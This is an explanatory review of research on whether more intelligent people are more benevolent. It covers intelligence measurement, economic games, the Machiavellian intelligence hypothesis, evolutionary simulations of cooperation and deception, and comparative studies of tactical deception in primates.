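# Machiavellian intelligence and whether cognitive ability predicts benevolence in humans

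## What cognitive ability, cooperation and benevolence mean and how they are measured

Psychologists, economists and evolutionary biologists disagree about whether more intelligent people are also more benevolent. Some argue that intelligence evolved partly to outwit rivals, which suggests that the cleverest people should be the best at exploiting others. Others expect cleverer people to be kinder. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson list laboratory experiments in which more intelligent participants were less generous, others in which they were more generous, and a few that found no difference. This dispute is about actual people, so it is narrower than the one over the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

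Elinder and Erixson also collect several reasons to expect more intelligent people to be kinder. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested in 1981 that ethical reasoning may be an evolutionary side effect of a highly developed intelligence. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued in 1994 that intelligent people better understand the needs and perspectives of others. Other researchers note that a capable person can more easily replace what she gives away, so generosity is less of a sacrifice and can advertise her abilities, or that she may see more clearly how favours will return to her. However, someone who gives to advertise her abilities or collect favours may care no more about the recipient than others do. The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, examined whether more intelligent players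 might instead extract a surplus from less intelligent partners.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the claim that intelligence evolved to handle social competition, through alliances and cooperation as well as deceit. It is distinct from Machiavellianism, a personality trait that varies from person to person and consists of a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others.

### Cognitive ability and general intelligence

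Cognitive ability is performance on tests of reasoning, verbal and spatial problems, which serves as a measurable proxy for intelligence. Thousands of these tests exist, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, even when the tasks look different. Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904, and John Carroll found it again when he re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century.

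Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general intelligence, or *g*. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, skills peculiar to a single test, and error, including the effect of having a good day. The correlations are among the most reliable findings in psychology, but nobody knows what causes them.

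The best way to measure *g* is to give people a long battery of different tests and extract the common factor. Researchers who study generosity or cooperation seldom have time for that, so they usually use a shorter test, often Raven's Progressive Matrices. *Validity of the Draw a Person*, a paper on a drawing-based intelligence test, explains that each Raven's item shows a logical pattern with one element missing, and the participant picks the missing piece from six or eight options. The standard form has 60 items of increasing difficulty. Although the items contain no words, scores correlate well with *g*.

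Military records offer much larger samples. Elinder and Erixson describe the test that Sweden gave nearly all its young men when they enlisted at 18 or 19. Its four parts covered logical, verbal and spatial ability and technical comprehension. The army combined the results into a nine-point scale on which 1 corresponds to an IQ below 76, 5 to an IQ between 96 and 104, and 9 to an IQ above 126. Recruits had a reason to try because higher scores led to more attractive postings.

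American researchers often use college admission scores instead. The SAT and the ACT both measure *g* to a large degree, although the companies behind them market them as tests of academic achievement. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* reports that SAT scores correlate at 0.82, and ACT scores at 0.77, with *g* as measured by a US military test battery. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* explains that a simple equation converts SAT scores to an IQ scale.

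Weaker substitutes include vocabulary tests, memory tests and people's own ratings of their mathematical skill. Some experiments use the cognitive reflection test, which consists of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. It measures the habit of checking first impressions as well as the ability to reason, so its results may not hold for *g*.

The IQ scale expresses scores from different tests in common units. Its average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. People described in a study as "one standard deviation apart" in cognitive ability differ by 15 IQ points, roughly the gap between someone with an average score and someone who outscores 84% of the population.

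### Cooperation, prosocial behaviour and benevolence

Measuring how well people treat others is harder, partly because the same act can have different explanations. For example, a woman might clear the snow from her neighbour's path. If the two have agreed to take turns, she is cooperating. She loses half an hour that morning, but both benefit over the winter. A passer-by who sees her do it knows that she helped but not why. If the neighbour is moving away that afternoon and will never learn who helped him, she most likely did it because she wanted him to have a clear path.

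Cooperation means choosing the action that is best for the pair or group when another action would benefit oneself more immediately. Cooperating may well benefit the cooperator later. Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others, whatever the motive. Benevolence, or care, is concern for others' welfare for its own sake, and people show it by their willingness to give something up for others and get nothing in return.

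Researchers do not consistently distinguish cooperation from benevolence. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, searched four leading psychology journals for articles on either topic and found that only 70 of 273 defined their terms. Some definitions are based on intention, some on consequences and some on what society approves of. Praying privately for a sick friend is prosocial if the definition requires only an intention to help, but not if it requires an actual benefit. An employee who compliments the boss in the hope of promotion intends the boss to feel good and probably succeeds, so the compliment is prosocial under both definitions, even though its motive is self-interested.

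"Altruism" also has several meanings. Many psychologists use it for a motive, the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare. Economists tend to use it for any act that benefits someone else at a loss to the actor, and evolutionary biologists measure that loss in surviving offspring over a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry defines it as the desire to benefit another person for that person's sake, which is the sense closest to benevolence.

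The entry also shows why motives are hard to infer from behaviour. A driver who slows down near playing children may be acting from both altruism and self-interest, because she cares about them and also fears prosecution. Genuine concern for others also does not always involve sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket may ring the box office purely so that a stranger can have the seat, and he loses nothing by doing so.

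When a person gives up something she values without expecting anything in return, that is better evidence that she cares about others than a gesture that requires no sacrifice, which someone with very little goodwill might also make. This evidence needs careful interpretation in studies of intelligence, because if more intelligent people earn more, the same donation is a smaller sacrifice for them.

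### The prisoner's dilemma

Economic games are the main laboratory tool for studying these outcomes. Participants make choices that determine how much money they and others take home. Claiming to be generous on a questionnaire is free, but Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games* that players must give up money to look more generous than they are.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and Albert Tucker named it in 1950, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Proto and colleagues used the following payoffs, in experimental units:

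| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | Player 48, partner 48 | Player 12, partner 50 |
| **Player defects** | Player 50, partner 12 | Player 25, partner 25 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns the player 50 instead of 48. If the partner defects, defecting earns 25 instead of 12. A player who cares only about her own payoff therefore defects in either case. If her partner reasons the same way, each earns 25, when they could have earned 48 each by cooperating.

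In a one-shot game, the two players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Thielmann and colleagues therefore class it as a situation in which people can express unconditional concern for others. It is an imperfect test of that concern because a player's choice also depends on what she expects her partner to do.

With the payoffs above, a player's choice depends heavily on what she expects her partner to do. Suppose she values each unit her partner receives at some fraction *w* of a unit for herself. If she is sure that her partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth 48 + 48*w* to her and defecting is worth 50 + 12*w*, so she cooperates when *w* is above about 0.06. If she is sure that her partner will defect, cooperating is worth 12 + 50*w* and defecting is worth 25 + 25*w*, so she cooperates only when *w* is above 0.52. A trusting player who cares little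 about her partner may therefore cooperate, while a suspicious player who cares much more may defect.

In a repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds. Experimenters often leave the number of rounds to chance by setting a fixed continuation probability, the probability that another round follows. Proto and colleagues used probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, which give averages of four and two rounds.

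Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. Suppose her partner cooperates until she defects, then defects in every later round. With a continuation probability of 0.75, she can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units if she always cooperates. If she always defects, she gets 50 in the first round and an expected 3 × 25 = 75 after that, or 125 in all. At a probability of 0.5, the totals are 96 and 75.

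Cooperating in a repeated game carries a risk, since the partner may always defect. If both the player and her partner can only follow a cooperative strategy or always defect, cooperating is her better choice only when she thinks the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above about 16% at a continuation probability of 0.75, or about 38% at 0.5. Cooperation in a repeated game can therefore reflect foresight, self-control and a good guess about the partner, all of which a clever egoist might have.

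Cooperation can result from exploitation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an extortion strategy in which a player cooperates at random in slightly more than half the rounds, defects in the others, and answers defection with defection. The partner then earns most by cooperating every time. With the payoffs above and an even split of rounds, the partner would average 30 units per round, more than the 25 from mutual defection, while the extortioner would average 49. Anyone who counted only the partner's choices would record perfect cooperation. One weakness of the strategy is that two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other.

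### The dictator game and the public goods game

The dictator game involves no strategy. One person receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Researchers treat giving as a measure of altruism, although an even split may reflect a belief in fairness more than affection for the recipient. In some versions the recipient is a charity, which makes the game more like ordinary donation.

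The amount a person gives in a dictator game depends on the price of giving as well as on her concern for the recipient, so someone who gives nothing may still care about the recipient. In the standard game, each dollar the recipient gets costs the giver a dollar. A person who values a stranger's dollar half as much as her own, and has no special attachment to equality, will therefore keep everything. If the experimenter triples every gift, as in one variant that Thielmann and colleagues describe, the same person will give everything away.

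The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each member receives an endowment and privately chooses how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, regardless of how much each paid in. In a group of *N*, a member who starts with *e* and contributes *g* ends with *e* − *g* + (*m*/*N*) × (total contributions), where the multiplier *m* is larger than 1 but smaller than *N*.

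In a public goods game, four people might each receive 20 tokens, and any tokens they put into a shared pot are doubled and divided equally among them. Each person ends with 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one person contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that person ends with 50 and the others with 30 each. Each token contributed returns only half a token to the contributor but increases the group's total by one. As in the prisoner's dilemma, contributions in a game played once are hard to interpret because they depend partly on what people expect the others to do.

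Thielmann and colleagues conclude that researchers can rarely isolate a motive with a single game. Comparing the same person's choices across games is more informative. For example, someone who cooperates with a regular partner but keeps everything in a dictator game looks strategic, while someone who is generous in both looks more like a person who cares about others.

### How to read a correlation

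Most studies of intelligence and benevolence express their results as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Squaring *r* gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, which is 1% for an *r* of 0.1 and 9% for an *r* of 0.3.

These percentages are hard to picture. If two measures with correlation *r* follow a joint normal distribution, a person above the median on one has a ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π chance of being above the median on the other, which is 50% when there is no correlation. The last column below shows where someone with an IQ of 115 is predicted to stand on the second measure.

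| *r* | Variance shared | Chance of being above the median on both, given one | Share of people outscored, for an IQ of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 69% |

A correlation of 0.1 is therefore almost useless for judging an individual, although across a million people it can amount to a noticeable difference.

Unreliable measurement shrinks the observed correlation between intelligence and benevolence. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.3, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and a single choice in a game has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will on average observe a correlation of 0.2. Samples of university students usually shrink it further, because admission removes many of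 the lower scorers. Upbringing can increase the correlation. Elinder and Erixson note that more intelligent people may be more likely to grow up among parents and peers who promote prosocial values, which would produce a correlation even if intelligence itself had no effect on kindness.

Studies of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person gives to charity, often report a percentage increase for each standard deviation of cognitive ability. The increase is usually relative to the starting rate, so if 10 people in 100 give, a 40% increase brings the number to 14, not 50.

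## Theories that social intelligence evolved for manipulation or for cooperation

Before the 1980s, most scientists thought that intelligence evolved to solve physical problems, such as finding food, remembering safe places and, in the human lineage, making tools. They regarded complex societies as a by-product of technical skill. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, recalls a few researchers who suspected the reverse. In 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead, impressed by the social manoeuvring of male baboons, proposed that social challenges might select for greater intelligence. Alison Jolly developed the idea in 1966. The lemurs she studied lived in highly social groups but seemed inept with objects, so technical intelligence could hardly explain their social life. She suggested that complex social living came first and that general intelligence grew out of it.

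### Humphrey's social function of intellect

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar conclusion ten years later in *The social function of intellect* (1976) and credited Jolly in a postscript. He wanted to explain why apes in laboratories solve reasoning problems far harder than any they seem to face in the wild, given that natural selection tends to remove abilities that animals do not need. Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they led the simplest lives of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food and few predators. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal. Neither species seemed to need what Humphrey called creative intellect, the ability to infer what will follow from a new combination of events.

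Humphrey proposed that primates need their intellect to deal with one another. He thought living with others was harder than living alone, and that Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. Young primates learn how to live by spending a long childhood among experienced elders, so selection favours long dependence and groups of mixed ages. Group members then quarrel over scarce food and mates. Each gains by keeping the group together and also by outmanoeuvring the others. To do both, an animal has to predict how others will respond to its moves, as a chess player does. The evidence it has to work from is ambiguous and keeps changing as a result of its own actions.

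Humphrey's essay was less cynical than much of what followed. He proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together". He also thought the comparison with chess failed in one respect, because a chess player wants only to win, while social animals temper their selfishness with sympathy. By sympathy he meant a tendency to identify with a partner and partly adopt the partner's goals. He guessed that it was an adaptation but admitted that nobody had yet worked out its biological role in detail.

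### How the idea became "Machiavellian"

The primatologist Frans de Waal brought Machiavelli into the subject with *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). He used passages from Machiavelli to explain the decisions of chimpanzees he had watched form and break alliances at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. But he had misgivings about the label "Machiavellian". In a note from the 1998 edition, quoted in a Montreal Review essay that defends Machiavelli's reputation, he described an adult male waiting for the right moment to make peace with a rival. He wrote that such reconciliation takes a great deal of intelligence, but that a vocabulary of one-upmanship leaves it out.

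Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten made the comparison the name of a hypothesis in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They reprinted the papers by Jolly and Humphrey and added recent studies of alliances, of what monkeys know about each other's relationships, and of tactical deception, in which an animal misleads another by using a normal behaviour in an unusual context. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018) write in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* that Byrne and Whiten drew three separate claims from Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have evolved mental adaptations for dealing with them, that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, and that it selects for better social cognition in particular.

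Studies of human benevolence mostly rely on tests of reasoning, so it matters whether social life selected for general intelligence or only for specialised social skills. If it selected for general intelligence, those tests measure the ability that the hypothesis is meant to explain. If it selected only for specialised skills, a person's score on a matrix puzzle may be only weakly related to her talent for manipulation or friendship.

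Byrne and Whiten did not choose between these claims. In *Machiavellian intelligence*, the opening chapter of the sequel *Machiavellian Intelligence II*, Whiten and Byrne (1997) conceded that the 1988 book had not contained a single clear definition of the hypothesis. They called the name "a banner for a cluster of hypotheses" that all link intelligence to the problems of social living, and suspected that vagueness had helped make it popular. According to a 1998 review in *Choice*, the sequel's essays did more to show the variety of subjects the idea applied to than to advance it.

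The anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed the idea into the social brain hypothesis, which is easier to test because researchers can compare the size of a species' brain with the size of its groups. In *The social brain*, Dunbar (2003) argues that the mental demands of living in groups with complex bonds selected for a larger "executive" brain, mainly the neocortex. Dunbar treats this as another name for the Machiavellian hypothesis, but the emphasis has shifted from outwitting companions to maintaining many close relationships.

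### What Byrne and Whiten meant by the word

In a passage from their 1988 preface that The Montreal Review reproduces, Byrne and Whiten predicted that the name "Machiavellian intelligence" would lead critics to accuse them of emphasising "the nastier side of primate social behaviour". Shirley Strum and two colleagues did criticise the approach in the 1997 sequel, writing that looking at primates through Machiavelli's eyes oversimplifies the challenges of social life.

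Byrne replies that Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, cooperative, kind and generous until it was no longer to their advantage. The hypothesis therefore covers friendship, reconciliation and support for relatives as much as deceit. Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions, who later help them in fights. When two friends fight, one soon makes friendly overtures, which usually repair the relationship. A monkey whose relative is attacked may attack a lower-ranking relative of the attacker. Deception is another of these tactics. In one case, a young monkey screamed when an adult was monopolising good food, and its high-ranking mother rushed over and drove the adult off, leaving the food to her offspring.

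Byrne resists the milder name "social intelligence" because it could obscure how these behaviours benefit the animal or its kin. He writes, "The ultimate benefits are selfish; the proximate means may be altruistic, or not." Ultimate benefits here are effects on survival and reproduction over many generations, and proximate means are the animal's actions and motives at the time.

### The arms race between manipulators and detectors

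Many of these authors thought that social competition could drive intelligence steadily upwards, in a process that Humphrey called a ratchet. In its Machiavellian form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some animals in a group are slightly better than the rest at manipulating others. They win more food, allies and mates, leave more offspring and pass on some of their ability.
2. As manipulators become common, gullible animals lose more often. Selection now favours animals that can detect manipulation.
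3. Once most of the group can see through the old tricks, only subtler manipulators still profit from them, so selection favours greater subtlety.
4. Subtler manipulation again favours better detection, and the cycle repeats.

Physical problems do not usually escalate in this way. An animal that remembers where it stored its nuts gains about the same benefit however clever its neighbours are, and at some point a better memory is no longer worth the extra brain tissue. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, explain that when a trait's benefit is fixed but its drawbacks increase, selection holds the trait at an optimum. The trait keeps changing only if the problem keeps growing, as it does in an arms race, where each animal has to deal with the increasing intelligence of the others.

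The argument depends on several assumptions. Humphrey named three: cleverer animals have more social success, social success leads to more offspring, and offspring inherit the ability. The competitors must also belong to one breeding population, so that the winners' descendants become the next generation's opponents. Finally, the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. Humphrey expected time to be the limit, since an animal that spends the morning socialising has to be twice as productive in the afternoon.

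Ben‐Dor and Barkai doubt that such a process could explain two million years of human brain growth. Archaeologists have no independent measure of how intensely ancient people manipulated one another, so brain growth itself becomes the evidence for the pressure that supposedly caused it. The argument also doesn't explain where the energy for a larger brain came from. Ben‐Dor and Barkai favour a rival theory, in which human hunters depleted the largest prey and their descendants had to catch smaller and faster animals. Their criticism is strong against the claim that an arms race explains the whole history of the human brain, but weaker against the more modest claim that social competition can select for intelligence, which researchers can examine with models.

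### Neural networks that play social dilemmas

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated the process. Each individual in their model was a small artificial neural network, a set of linked units that converts inputs into an output. Its inputs were its own payoff and its partner's payoff in the previous round, and its output was the probability that it would cooperate in the next. It could have up to ten "cognitive" nodes, which performed calculations, and up to ten "context" nodes, which stored earlier states as a memory. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of these nodes, much as biologists use brain size. A network without any could only cooperate every time or defect every time.

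Each network played every other network in its population of 50. Some populations played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 7 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited. Others played a repeated snowdrift game, with payoffs of 5, 1, 8 and 2 for the same outcomes. This game resembles the choice facing two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, who would each prefer the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In a single round, selfish players would never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but would cooperate about 23% of the time in the snowdrift game.

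A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus 0.01 for each node, because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's oxygen. Fitter networks left more offspring, and mutations changed the connections or added or removed nodes. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

Strategies like those human players use emerged without being designed. Some networks resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but forgave one or two defections before retaliating. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats its last move if the payoff was good enough and otherwise switches. Others were false cooperators, which cooperated at first and then defected. All of these strategies need memory or calculation, so where they do well, the benefit of extra nodes outweighs the penalty for having them.

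Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. An arms race appeared at that point, and its form depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, fairly uncooperative but responsive strategies drove selection for intelligence while cooperation was rare. When at least half of all choices were cooperative, tit-for-tat drove it instead, and selection was stronger when tit-for-tat was more common (a correlation of 0.55).

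This supports the claim that the demands of reciprocity can select for intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence made the networks more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with higher average intelligence cooperated somewhat less on average (correlation −0.23). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was practically zero (0.009). The clearer effect in both games was that cooperation swung between greater extremes in more intelligent populations. Responsive players directed their cooperation towards other cooperators, and cooperation spread. Once it was common, simple networks that always cooperated could prosper too, and defectors and false cooperators could easily exploit them.

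The model is far simpler than primate life. Each population played only one game, and no network could choose its partners or learn about them from third parties. The networks also had no equivalent of concern for a partner, since only their own payoff counted. The model can therefore show when cooperation benefits an individual, but not when concern for others evolves.

### Why cooperation creates an opening for deceivers

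False cooperators turned up in that simulation as one strategy among many. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, made deceivers the subject of a simpler model. Cooperating gives a partner a benefit *b* and costs the cooperator *c*. The population contains three types:

- Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with partners who cooperate.
- Honest defectors always defect and do nothing to hide it.
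- Tactical deceivers always defect as well, but pay a cost *d* to conceal it, for example by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about what they did.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes. They cooperate with honest defectors in a share *s* of interactions. They also fail to recognise deceivers with probability *q*, so they cooperate with deceivers in a share *q* + *s* − *qs*. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, a cooperator earns *b* − *c* per round, a rare honest defector earns *sb*, and a rare deceiver earns *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*. Deceivers therefore spread if

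*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*.

Suppose *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2, *q* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2. A cooperator earns 1.00, an honest defector 0.30 and a deceiver 1.06, so deceivers spread. If cooperators helped everyone, an honest defector would earn 1.50 and a deceiver 1.30, so concealment would be a disadvantage. Deception is advantageous only because cooperators exclude the defectors they recognise. If they also recognised half of the deceivers, so that *q* fell to 0.5, a deceiver would earn 0.70 and could not spread.

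If *q* stays at 0.8, deceivers replace the cooperators they exploit. Each deceiver then loses 0.2 of its payoff by trying to fool partners who would have defected anyway. Honest defectors avoid that loss and take over, which leaves neither cooperation nor deception. Deception can last only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson modelled this by setting *q* equal to one minus the share of deceivers, assuming that cooperators learn to spot deception when they meet it often. With the other numbers unchanged, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Everyone's payoff is then about 0.56 per round, compared with 1.00 in a population of cooperators alone. If deceiving lowers a player's payoff by only 0.1, half the population deceives.

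The model covers only part of the arms race, because the cooperators' ability to detect deception changes by a fixed rule instead of evolving. It does suggest that an arms race might end if cooperators become so good at detecting deception that faking cooperation lowers an individual's payoff as much as cooperating does (*d* = *c*). Even a deceiver who always escapes detection would then do no better than a cooperator, so the easiest way to look like a reliable friend may be to cooperate.

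### Accounts that put cooperation first

Other researchers think that competition cannot explain what is distinctive about human minds. In 2007, the psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello argued for a "Vygotskian" intelligence hypothesis, named after Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who believed that children's thinking develops through interaction with others. They accepted that competition had shaped primate intelligence in general, but argued that humans also form shared goals. When two people carry a table, for example, both want to move it together, both know they share this goal, and each keeps track of the other's part. They thought this kind of collaboration led people to understand that the same thing can look different from another point of view.

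The evidence for the cooperative theory came largely from comparing apes with young children. Chimpanzees competing for food can take account of what a rival sees, but they make poor use of a human's helpful pointing, which infants follow easily. When an adult suddenly stopped taking part in a shared task, children under two tried to bring the adult back in, and chimpanzees did not. Because the chimpanzees were captive and their partners were human, the comparison may underestimate how well chimpanzees work with each other.

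In their work on the cooperative breeding hypothesis, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy and the primatologists Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik pointed out that human children depend on adults for many years and that mothers often have another baby before the last one can feed itself. Mothers therefore needed help from fathers, grandmothers and others. Infants who could win over these helpers were more likely to survive, and the helpers had to be tolerant and attentive to need. According to this account, this attentiveness made already clever apes more willing to share information and to teach, which allowed their intelligence to develop further.

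Marmosets, small monkeys that also raise their young cooperatively, offer some support. In an experiment by Burkart and colleagues, marmosets pulled food within reach of a neighbour even though they received none themselves. But marmosets are not known for great intelligence, and Byrne notes that bird species living in larger groups, which are often cooperative breeders, seem to have smaller brains. Supporters reply that helpfulness raises intelligence only in species that already have capable brains. If so, humans' readiness to help and their ability to reason have partly separate origins.

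Another theory is that large brains evolved for cultural learning, or learning from other people. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* contrasts this theory with the view that large brains evolved for strategic thinking about relationships.

These accounts still involve self-interest in the evolutionary sense. Helping spreads the helper's genes if it benefits relatives or partners the helper depends on. The accounts differ from the Machiavellian hypothesis mainly over which activities made intelligence useful. McNally and Jackson's model makes the two sides harder to separate, because in it deceivers have more to gain when people rely more on cooperation.

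### Singer's by-product argument

Peter Singer's explanation of ethics does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he accepted that reasoning evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But he argued that people who can reason for one purpose cannot easily stop at the conclusions that are useful to them. He compared reason to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. For example, people learned to count to keep track of their possessions, and counting eventually led them to prove theorems about prime numbers.

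Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Someone who wants her group to accept her conduct has to offer reasons that the others could accept too. "It benefits me" will not persuade them, so she appeals to a principle that counts the interests of everyone in the group. She can then ask why the principle should apply only to the group, and she may find no good answer. Concern that began with family and tribe can therefore extend to strangers, even though helping strangers did not benefit her ancestors.

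Humphrey similarly thought that the intelligence primates evolved for dealing with one another later produced philosophical and scientific systems, and that civilisation was too recent to have had much evolutionary effect. If social intelligence could lead to science, it could presumably also lead to impartial ethics.

Singer's argument does not show that people who recognise the importance of others' interests will care about them. A clever person may see that her own interests are no more important than a stranger's and keep her money anyway. She may also use her intelligence to find excuses. The argument works only if people have some wish to act on reasons they could defend to others, and this wish may not grow with reasoning ability.

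### Evolutionary function and personal motive

Whether intelligence evolved for manipulation or for cooperation doesn't establish whether clever people are manipulative or kind, because the function of a trait is different from a person's motive. A trait's function is the effect on survival and reproduction that caused it to spread. A motive is what someone wants when they act. Parental love spread because loved children were more likely to survive and have children of their own. But a father sits up with his sick daughter because he wants her to get better, not because he wants to spread his genes, and parents love adopted children too.

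Ben‐Dor and Barkai draw on the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished what a trait is for from how it works in the individual. Motives are part of how it works. Tinbergen also warned that a trait's present usefulness can show why it persists but is uncertain evidence of why it first evolved. Even if people today used their intelligence mostly to deceive each other, this would not prove that intelligence evolved for deceit.

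An ability can also serve purposes other than the one that made it spread. If people evolved the ability to read faces in order to catch liars, a nurse can still use it to notice that a patient is hiding his pain. Similarly, a swindler depends on language and shared attention, even if both evolved for working together, and on his victim's habit of trusting a partner.

Deception does not require an intention to deceive. Byrne thinks that most recorded cases in monkeys arise from quick learning. A young monkey that once screamed in distress and ended up with food may scream again without any idea of what its mother believes. McNally and Jackson point to the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that humans may deceive others better when they have deceived themselves, because a sincere person shows no signs of nervousness. For example, someone could sincerely think he is a generous friend while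 taking more than he gives.

In both the Machiavellian and cooperative accounts, helpful behavior spread because it tended to benefit the helpers or their relatives. If so, people's concern should be strongest for family, friends and useful partners, and weaker for strangers who can never repay it. But selection could have produced this pattern by giving people real affection for those around them, and that affection can extend to people who bring them no benefit.

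These theories are also about why a whole species became intelligent, whereas studies of human benevolence compare people within one species. The arms-race argument assumes that cleverer individuals had more social success, but they could have achieved it by cheating, by detecting cheats or by choosing and keeping good friends. The argument is therefore compatible with a negative, positive or zero correlation between cognitive ability and benevolence.

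## Comparisons across species of deception, brain size and social life

If social competition made primates intelligent, species whose members deceive one another more often should have larger brains, and so should species with more demanding social lives. Biologists have tested both predictions by comparing species. Monkeys and apes that live together for years soon see through a trick, so deception has to be rare and subtle to work. This makes it hard to study, since a single researcher may see only a handful of cases and hesitate to publish them.

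### The records of tactical deception

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten got around this problem by pooling other people's observations. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists asking for cases of tactical deception, and assembled 75 records (Whiten and Byrne, 1988, *Tactical deception in primates*). The animals in these records hid things, distracted others, gave a false impression of their intentions, provoked a third animal into dealing with a rival, or diverted an attacker onto a bystander.

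Hans Kummer recorded one case while watching hamadryas baboons from a cliff. An adult female spent 20 minutes edging about two metres, still seated, to a place behind a rock 50 centimetres high. There she began to groom a young male, which the unit's leader often did not tolerate. Kummer could tell that the leader saw her tail, back and the top of her head, but not her arms or face, and that the young male was bending down out of sight. Whiten and Byrne thought she was taking account of what the leader could see. In a commentary on their article, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied that she might need only a sense of which objects block a line of sight, with no idea of what the leader was thinking.

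A species' rate of deception is a poor measure of its malice because every deception counts the same, whether or not it is malicious. Kummer's baboon, for example, concealed a friendly act. Another contributor, Stuart Altmann, suggested that the most common form of deception may be pretending not to notice a companion, as when a mother avoids looking at a youngster begging for milk. Some records do describe treachery. A chimpanzee called Puist would hold out her hand to a female opponent as if to make peace, then seize her when she took it. Low-ranking apes learned to hesitate when Puist approached.

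Raw counts also depend on how much researchers have watched each species. Whiten and Byrne sent 59 of their questionnaires to people who studied baboons, macaques and their relatives, but only seven to people who studied lemurs and other prosimians, of whom three replied. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (Byrne and Whiten, 1992), a later analysis of a larger catalogue, therefore adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group, since 12 records from 60 studies is a lower rate than four from ten. After the adjustment, baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their close relatives had none.

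### Whether larger brains go with more deception

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, tested the Machiavellian hypothesis directly with these records. They compared 18 species from all the major branches of primates. After they controlled for how much each species had been studied, the volume of a species' neocortex, the outer layer that makes up much of a primate's brain, predicted its rate of deception well. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the group had a significant effect.

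Byrne and Corp concluded that their results fit the idea that social challenges enlarged the neocortex. They suggested that an animal deceives by learning quickly and knowing a great deal about its companions, and that a small neocortex limits both. They found no effect of group size, which fits this account a little less well, because animals in larger groups have more companions to compete with and deceive. But a study of 18 species can easily miss a real effect, since even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant.

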